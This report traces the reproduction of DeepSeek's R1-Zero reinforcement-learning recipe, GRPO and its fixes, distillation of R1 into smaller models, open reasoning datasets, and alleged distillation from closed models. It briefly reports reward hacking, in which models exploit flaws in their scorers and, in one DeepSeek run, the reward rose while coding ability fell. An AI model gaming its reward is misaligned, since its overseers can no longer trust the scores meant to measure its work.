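R1-Zero started out as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula used for GPT-3 gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about ten times GPT-3's total.

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and a program scored them. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

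Each score had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and 0 otherwise. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning because of reward hacking, in which a model in a long training run learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

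The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. If answer i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them are correct, and only accuracy counts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

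PPO, the older and more common algorithm, estimates advantages with a second neural network, which takes a lot of memory because it is usually about as large as the model itself. This network also has to predict from a half-written answer whether the final result will be right, which is difficult when the model often revises its reasoning halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a second network.

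GRPO also limits how much the model can change in one round. It maximises the average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to answer i, divided by the probability the answer had when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more likely beyond the upper limit brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

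R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common.

The run took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000 and that the further training for R1 cost $92,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. These figures exclude the base model and earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

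### What DeepSeek left out

The January 2025 paper described the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages, but it did not give enough detail to repeat the work exactly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the reproductions up to May, notes that DeepSeek had not released the training data or the configurations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had not released its training code either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, describes the problems R1-Zero was trained on as coming "from unknown sources".

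DeepSeek later filled in many of these gaps. In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It gives the learning rate, the number of answers per problem, the maximum answer length and several other settings. DeepSeek also released samples of the training problems, though not the full set. An expanded version of the paper from January 2026 lists about 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 8,000 bug-fixing tasks.

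The published numbers still don't match. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step, or 332,800 in total, counting repeats. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 problems, more than twice the number of reasoning problems it lists. The list may describe R1's data, and R1-Zero's may have been different. Nobody outside the company can check without the full dataset.

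R1-Zero's reported score also changed between versions of the paper. The survey gives it as 71.0%, while later versions of the paper give 77.9%. Longer training might explain the difference. Guo and colleagues report that performance jumped at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Teams reproducing the work could have used that information in January, but by September they had worked out their own settings.

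### The first hundred days

The table lists the best-known reproductions that used reinforcement learning. The dates for SimpleRL-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR are the latest possible, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), dated 21 March, cites all three. Liu's group also trained its own model, Oat-Zero. Most of the scores and problem counts come from the survey.

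| Project | Public by (2025) | Starting model | Size of the run | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 24 January | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Under $30 | None (number puzzles) |
| DAPO | 17 March | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17,000 problems | 50.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 21 March | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 8,000 problems | 36.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 21 March | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 129,000 problems | 48.1% |
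| DeepScaleR | 21 March | DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 40,000 problems | 43.1% |
| Oat-Zero | 21 March | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 216 chip-hours | 43.3% |

TinyZero's developers trained a small model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 46 from 3, 7 and 25, the model could write 3 × 7 + 25, and a few lines of code can check the answer. The developers wanted to see whether a tiny model would also learn to recheck its own work, as R1-Zero had. They put the cost at under $30, so almost anyone could try the method, but a model that is good at Countdown is still far from a general reasoning model.

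The larger projects can be compared with DeepSeek's own attempt to apply its method to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which scored 47%. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both beat that score. By May, Zhang and colleagues could list three more projects that had beaten it from the same base model, the best of them with 60.4%. DeepSeek itself scored much higher, 72.6%, by fine-tuning this base model on R1's outputs.

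None of these projects matched the full R1-Zero, whose base model was about 20 times larger. Only companies with their own large base models reached that level. The survey lists ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 at 86.7% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 85.7%, both above R1's 79.8%. It is hard to say how much the R1 paper helped them, since Alibaba, for example, had released a reasoning model two months before R1.

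Small teams could take part because the runs were cheap. Liu's group trained Oat-Zero in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent for that time. R1-Zero's run used about 470 times as many chip-hours, on newer chips.

According to the survey, DeepScaleR surpassed o1-preview on this exam with only 1.5 billion parameters (published scores for o1-preview range from 40% to 44.6%). But the model its developers started from already scored 28.9%, about two-thirds of DeepScaleR's final score. DeepSeek had trained that model on R1's outputs and released its weights. DeepScaleR therefore combined the published method, released weights and model outputs, so its result isn't good evidence of what developers could achieve with the paper alone.

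Hugging Face's Open-R1 project contributed mainly data. It published 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's worked solutions and trained its own mathematics model to imitate those solutions. This collection was the main source for 72,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's training problems.

As in the comparisons with o1, the 2024 exam is a weak measure of ability. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 36.0% on the 2025 exam, 12 points lower than on the 2024 one. The newer exam may have been harder for it, or its base model may have been trained on some of the older problems.

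### DAPO and the missing 17 points

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is the best test of how closely a capable team could reproduce DeepSeek's results from the paper. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model DeepSeek had used, and trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems from the web and competition sites. It scored 30%, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. Other groups had had similar difficulties, and the team suspected that the R1 paper left out important details.

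They then added five changes, one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + skip problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

The first and third changes deal with answers that are too long. Training systems cut answers off at a length limit and usually count them as wrong, which can penalize the model for reasoning that was sound up to that point. The team first left such answers out of the training signal, then added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

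Raising the upper clipping limit helps the model keep exploring. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the clip takes effect, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. The model therefore becomes more confident in what it already does and rarely learns anything unusual. Its answers to a problem become nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare. The team raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

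The fourth change gives every token equal weight. Ordinary GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging over the group, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. The change added only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

The largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping problems on which the model got everything right or everything wrong. As in the example with eight answers, these problems have zero advantages, so the model learns nothing from them. They also become more common as the model improves, so a growing share of each batch is wasted. The team kept drawing new problems until the batch contained only useful ones. The team tested each change on top of the previous ones, so the gains might have looked different in another order.

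DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest another reason for the gap. DAPO's team and DeepSeek both collected 8,192 answers per round and updated the model 16 times on them. But in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows a probability to grow elevenfold before the clip takes effect. Guo and colleagues say this setting is crucial because a low value discards the learning signal from many tokens. Over 16 updates, a model can easily reach a limit of 20%. DAPO's team had found the same problem and loosened the limit slightly.

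The clipping limit probably explains some of the 17 points, but it is impossible to say how many. DeepSeek doesn't give the value it used for its own 32-billion-parameter run. The two teams also trained on different problems, and DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 20,480 for DAPO.

An expert team following only the paper reached about two-thirds of DeepSeek's score, then made up the rest within eight weeks of the release. DAPO reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. Its developers then published their code, their data and all five changes, so the next team did not have to rediscover them.

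### Which missing details were easy to replace

The training problems were the easiest gap to fill. By May 2025, Zhang and colleagues had listed 16 public datasets for this kind of training, each with between 1,000 and 773,000 problems. Many drew on old competitions. DeepScaleR's developers, for example, collected AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. Most of the work was cleaning the data. Several teams removed problems that refer to a diagram or ask for a proof, and kept those that a model solves some of the time.

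DAPO's team also rewrote its problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, they used a language model to change the question to ask for a + b + c. A checking program can easily misread a formula because the same formula can be written in different ways, and using whole numbers avoids nearly all of these errors.

Even GRPO could be replaced, as TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero all used PPO instead. DeepSeek found that PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but did almost as well after tuning. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers used the better setting and found training stable. The survey concludes that variants of these algorithms differ little in theory, though their engineering changes make training steadier.

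Other parts of the recipe were optional too. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers found that a model quickly learns the right format without a separate reward for it. They also dropped the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, as did DAPO's team and several others. Skywork, another project in the survey, tested the penalty and found that its model's AIME score levelled off when it was kept. DeepSeek still succeeded with a small penalty, perhaps because it replaced the earlier model with the latest one every 400 steps.

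Shared code saved time but also spread mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined five public implementations of PPO, including those of SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the training signal by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula does not. GRPO has the same flaw by design. In the earlier example, a wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 100 tokens, that is −0.0058 per token, but over 1,000 tokens it is only −0.00058. The algorithm therefore penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong.

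DeepSeek presented the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu's group argues that part of the growth may come from this flaw. When they removed it, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall.

### What the base models could already do

The survey's overview of methods covers 15 reproductions. Ten started directly from a Qwen2.5 model, and four from Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The other, MiMo, started from a 7-billion-parameter base model built by its developer, the Chinese company Xiaomi. MiMo scored 56.4%, so the method does work on other models. But since the other 14 all used Qwen2.5 models, much of the method's success might be due to that family.

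Liu and colleagues investigated this by giving several base models 500 mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning. Most base models need a template, a short introduction that presents the text as a question for an assistant to answer. Without one, they may continue the question instead of answering it. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. The researchers suspect that Alibaba included questions with their answers in base training, which would mean these models were already partly fine-tuned.

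The choice of template can make reinforcement learning look far more powerful than it is. These are the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on five mathematics tests, before any further training:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 38.2% |

If a team used DeepSeek's template, its model's score would climb from zero, but much of the training would only restore an ability that the template had suppressed. The team could therefore overestimate how much reinforcement learning had added. Training still produced gains from a better starting point. With Qwen's template, the same model solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 13 after.

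In another experiment, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on primary-school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on much harder tests nearly doubled, but only when the researchers used Qwen's template. Training probably made the model use what it already knew more reliably, since simple arithmetic can't have taught it competition mathematics.

Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model that lacked that knowledge. After the researchers gave it more base training on mathematical text, the same reinforcement learning worked much better. Copying R1-Zero therefore requires a good base model, which the R1 paper doesn't supply.

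DeepSeek's own base model could also reason to some extent before reinforcement learning. When Liu's group ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, it already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha!" and sometimes rechecked its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with more rechecking were not necessarily more accurate. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the best.

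### How much credit the paper deserves

The ingredients of R1-Zero were all public before January 2025. DeepSeek had described GRPO eleven months earlier, other developers had used rewards from answer-checking programs in 2024, and Qwen2.5 was free to download. But outsiders lacked a reason to combine them this way, and many were still working on tree search and on scoring individual steps. The R1 paper reported that the simple version worked without either if it ran for long enough.

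This probably saved small groups several months. TinyZero was online after four days, which would have been impossible if its developers had first had to work out what to reward. The paper saved well-funded laboratories less time, since Moonshot had announced a comparable model on the same day as R1, and ByteDance needed only weeks to find its own fixes for GRPO.

A published method for a late stage of training can spread very quickly, but only among people who have a good model to apply it to. Teams reproduced R1-Zero's reinforcement learning within weeks because they could start from base models that others had already trained. EleutherAI had a more complete paper to work from when it tried to match GPT-3, but failed because it had to do the base training itself. If Alibaba had kept Qwen2.5 closed, most of the teams reproducing R1-Zero would have had to use weaker models, and the results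 with Llama-3.2-3B suggest that they would have achieved much less.

### Revisions and new uses

Most revisions of GRPO in 2025 simplified it. Liu's group removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. Without it, the advantages in the example with two correct answers out of eight become +0.75 and −0.25. The group called this version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", and used it to train Oat-Zero.

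Researchers also applied the method outside mathematics, to other tasks where they could check the model's output. The survey describes a project that trained a model to fix bugs in real software, rewarding it for how closely its fix matched the programmers' own. Others used the method for translation, chemical reactions and answering questions with the help of a search system. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) applied GRPO to a small model that can interpret images, using four H100 chips.

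In September 2025, a researcher told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential" in the field (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

The method is much harder to use when no program can check the answer. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek scored R1's responses with a neural network that imitates human preferences. It used this network only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with it led to reward hacking. In one longer run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

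## DeepSeek-R1's weights (2025): smaller models trained on its reasoning

DeepSeek released R1's weights with the paper on 20 January 2025 and allowed anyone to train other models on R1's outputs. On the same day, it released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's reasoning. DeepSeek found that training one 32-billion-parameter base model on R1's outputs worked far better than repeating R1's reinforcement learning on it.

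### What the licence allowed

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets people use, change and sell the work. Its announcement invited them to "Distill & commercialize freely!" (DeepSeek, 2025), and R1's model card (also hosted by AlphaNeural) allows "distillation for training other LLMs". DeepSeek had released the weights of its V2 and V3 models under its own licence agreement, according to a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

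DeepSeek also changed the terms of its paid API to let customers train models on the answers they bought. Those answers included the model's reasoning, according to the press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. OpenAI, by contrast, hid most of o1's reasoning and prohibited customers from using its models' answers to develop competitors.

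Collecting R1's reasoning was cheap. Its answers in one large public dataset average about 6,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens. A thousand answers therefore cost

1,000 × 6,000 × $2.19 / 1,000,000 ≈ $13,

and 100,000 answers about $1,300.

The API was enough for someone who only wanted text to train on. The weights made the supply permanent, because DeepSeek couldn't take back the downloads even if it later raised its prices or hid the reasoning. Running R1 needed a lot of hardware. Hugging Face fitted it on 16 H100 chips, but the memory filled up so quickly that it could handle only eight requests at a time, compared with 32 requests on 32 chips. Within two weeks, Amazon, Together AI and several other companies were offering R1 on their own servers, so people without such hardware could rent access from them.

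R1 was close to the best model available. On 24 January, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

### How DeepSeek made the six small models

The examples came from a version of R1 that had completed only its first stage of reinforcement learning. This version wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. When a program couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples.

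DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many reused from V3's training. The final set had 804,745 examples, about half in mathematics and a quarter in programming. They averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled 4.3 billion. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the computing cost of creating the data at $10,000. Buying the same amount of text through the API would have cost about $9,400, although a buyer would also have paid for the wrong answers that DeepSeek discarded.

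DeepSeek then fine-tuned six models that Alibaba and Meta had released, going through the data two or three times. It expected that reinforcement learning would improve these models substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

| Base model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority of 64 attempts | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
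| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.4% | 80.0% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.7% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 70.0% | 86.7% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | 78.1% | – | 71.2% | 64.6% |

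The 671-billion-parameter model in the table is DeepSeek's large base model after fine-tuning on the same examples, before R1's final round of reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning was part of training R1 itself, and the model isn't one of the six smaller ones. Its scores show how the same data affects a much larger model.

Outsiders had the weights, so they could check the six models immediately. Hugging Face ran all of them on the MATH-500 competition problems and got within about 3 points of DeepSeek's scores.

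### Why the smallest models did worse

All these models were trained on the same examples, so the differences between them come mainly from their base models. On the AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model scores only 3 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter model, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 27 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter model.

Part of the decline is a loss of reliability. If the 7-billion-parameter model tries each problem 64 times and gives its most common answer, it scores 83.3%, the same as the 32-billion-parameter model does with this method. The smaller model can evidently solve most of the problems, but it goes wrong more often on any one attempt. Making 64 attempts takes 64 times as much computation, which reduces the advantage of its small size. The smallest model reaches only 52.7% this way, so its weakness goes beyond unreliability.

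Science scores fall more steadily. The smallest model scores 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%. That model is small enough for a phone and scores three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME (28.9% against 9.3%), but GPT-4o is well ahead on GPQA, at 49.9%, so the mathematics scores alone are a misleading comparison of the two. The smallest model's weaker GPQA result fits the Berkeley researchers' 2023 conclusion that a model gets most of its knowledge from base training.

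The base models differ in more than size. The two smallest Qwen models specialise in mathematics, which probably raises their AIME scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores lower on the AIME than a Qwen model less than half its size, but higher on science.

### Reinforcement learning against distillation

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do equally well without learning from a larger one. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with much the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and science problems. The model wrote more than 5 million answers over more than 10,000 training steps. DeepSeek then compared it with the distilled model built on the same base.

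| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 |

This is the cleanest comparison of a published method with a model's outputs. The other cases involve different teams, base models and budgets. Here DeepSeek, which knew its own method better than anyone, tried both approaches on the same base model and ran the same tests. The distilled model scored higher on every test. The margin is small on MATH-500, probably because both models were close to a perfect score.

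DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run was competent, since it roughly matched Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a model of the same size. But an outside team later did better, using reinforcement learning on the same base model to reach 60.4% on the AIME, which closes about half of the gap with the distilled model. The distilled model may also have been trained on different problems from the reinforcement learning model, and its training included 200,000 examples of other tasks.

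The likely reason for the gap is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails, while a teacher's solution shows the student every step of an approach it might never have found. This handicaps weaker models more. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

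A later experiment, however, showed that reinforcement learning can work on a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek used it to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed, so it couldn't have been trained on the reasoning of such models. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The distilled model of the same size, which had a newer base, scored 55.5%.

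### What the comparison doesn't settle

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher model. Distillation worked because DeepSeek had already trained a 671-billion-parameter base model and then applied reinforcement learning to it. An outsider with the R1 paper but no access to R1 or another reasoning model would have had only the weaker option of applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. DeepSeek was in much the same position before R1. The result therefore favours model outputs over published methods for a laboratory that is catching up, but it is of little use to one trying to go first.

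None of the six students beat R1 on any of the tests that DeepSeek reports for them. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and 71.5% on GPQA. But their teacher was an unfinished version of R1, which generated the reasoning examples and scored only 74.0% on the AIME. The 32-billion-parameter student came within 2 points of this teacher on the AIME but was 9 points behind on GPQA. When DeepSeek fine-tuned its own large base model on the same examples, the resulting model beat the teacher by 4 points on the AIME. This may be because DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, so the student was not trained on the teacher's mistakes. The teacher's ability is a rough limit for this kind of training, though a large enough student can slightly exceed it.

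Reinforcement learning can improve a distilled model further. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model with two models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to it. The original averaged 42.9% over 12 tests, and the other two, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. So a copier with R1's weights and paper could combine distillation with reinforcement learning.

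### OpenThoughts and other public datasets

DeepSeek released the six students but not the full set of examples. With R1 freely available, others could make their own. Two weeks after the release, Hugging Face could already list several public datasets:

- Bespoke-Stratos, with 17,000 examples from R1.
- OpenThoughts-114K, with 114,000 examples from R1.
- Dolphin-R1, with 800,000 examples, some from R1, some from Google's closed Gemini Flash and 200,000 from an existing chat dataset.
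- A collection of 250,000 examples from DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama. A student of R1 had already become a teacher.

Hugging Face's own Open-R1 project followed with its large collection of R1's mathematics solutions. OpenThoughts, a project with members at Stanford, the University of Washington, the company Bespoke Labs and many other places, took 600,000 of these for its second dataset. Guha and colleagues describe how its models improved. These are the versions with 7 billion parameters, all scored by the same team:

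| Model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | R1 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | Mainly R1 | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 69.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 800,000 | R1 | 51.3% | 38.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter version of OpenThinker2 was the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. By June 2025 at the latest, outsiders had thus built a public equivalent of the training data DeepSeek had not released.

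Some of OpenThinker3's reported lead over DeepSeek's distilled model is doubtful. Guha and colleagues report a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA, but they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek reports 49.1%. With DeepSeek's figure, the lead would be under 5 points.

The project is more useful for its experiments. The team did more than 1,000 training runs to find out what makes a good dataset, most of them with 31,600 examples and the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Even though R1 wrote all the answers, students trained on the best source of programming questions scored 38.8% on average, while those trained on the worst scored 21.6%. Using the two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen.

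Other findings make it easier to build a dataset from a teacher model's answers. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times worked about as well as finding more questions, so a team can enlarge its dataset 16-fold just by running the teacher for longer. Removing wrong answers, as DeepSeek had done, brought no clear benefit. That is much less surprising if the student model is mainly learning how to work through a problem than if it is learning facts or results.

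### How far 1,000 examples can go

Some teams got good results with very little data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) picked 1,000 questions for their difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions with full reasoning. The model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME.

They raised this to 57% with a trick they call budget forcing. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so the model carries on and sometimes catches a mistake. The software can also cut the reasoning short. Muennighoff and colleagues say s1 beats o1-preview by up to 27%, but this is the relative difference between 57% and about 45% on the AIME.

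s1 isn't evidence of what R1's weights made possible, because its reasoning examples came from Gemini, a closed model. The team later replaced them with R1's reasoning in a version called s1.1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes. Another project, LIMO, also used about 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

Training on a thousand solutions from another model gave s1 a slightly higher AIME score (50%) than DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning with 5 million attempts (47%). The comparison is loose because s1 started from a model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), so few examples are enough because the ability to reason is already latent in the base model's weights.

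That is probably right for strong base models, but DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took a model of the same size to 72.6%, so there was still a lot to gain. Smaller students need much more data. Bespoke-Stratos had 17 times as many examples as s1, and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.3%. Guha and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter students on s1.1 and LIMO, and got better results from equal amounts of their own data. Their scores kept rising as they added examples.

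### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

It seems natural to copy from the most capable model available. Guha and colleagues tested this by having three open-weight models answer the same questions and training an identical student on each set of answers. The table gives the students' average scores across mathematics, programming and science tests:

| Teacher | Student's average, trained on mathematics questions | Student's average, trained on programming questions |
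|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6% | 42.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 30.6% | 29.0% |

R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance exam questions, but QwQ-32B was the better teacher. QwQ-32B is also far smaller and cheaper to run. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that QwQ's text was easier for the student to imitate because Alibaba made both QwQ-32B and the student's base model.

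Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the pattern is common. He says the developers of OpenThoughts and of Olmo, another open project, have had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher, he says, is often "a smaller, surprising model". He suggests open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. He also thinks finding good questions is now often harder than getting answers.

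If Lambert is right, a developer may lose little by using only open teachers. He also expects distillation to matter less over time. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers used to account for much of a model's improvement over its base, but developers now do far more reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Western developers with Chinese teachers

By 2026, American companies were openly training their models on the outputs of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and the company itself trained the base model on 45 trillion tokens.

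Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other open models in its "final training phase". The company describes this more precisely as an initial round of fine-tuning after base training, meant to "bootstrap" the later stages. This round took a small fraction of the compute, and most of the remaining compute after base training went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

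Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under a modified MIT License. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot says it published the finished model's weights so that researchers and developers could explore and refine them. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* page lists no base model weights and no training code. Developers can still use the model as a teacher, since a teacher only has to produce answers. Inkling's weights are also open, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026), so it can become a teacher in turn.

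Inkling scores higher than Kimi K2.5 on most of the tests that Thinking Machines reports. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scores 63.8% against Kimi's 51.3%. On GPQA it scores slightly lower, 87.2% against 87.9%. A model first trained on another's outputs can evidently overtake it, given a good base model and a lot of reinforcement learning. Kimi's data probably saved Thinking Machines some early work, such as teaching the model to reason at length in a usable format. The company hasn't reported a training run without that data, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it made.

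## Closed models as teachers (2024–2026): how much training on their outputs explains

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sell access to their best models but publish neither the weights nor the methods. A rival that trains on these models' answers therefore copies from outputs alone. American developers and the US government allege that Chinese laboratories have done this on a huge scale since late 2024. They have given a lot of detail about how much text the laboratories collected, but very little about how much it improved the laboratories' models.

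### The allegations

Around the time R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from users, according to Interconnects. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, spoke out the same month. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

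Anthropic published the first detailed figures eleven days later. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

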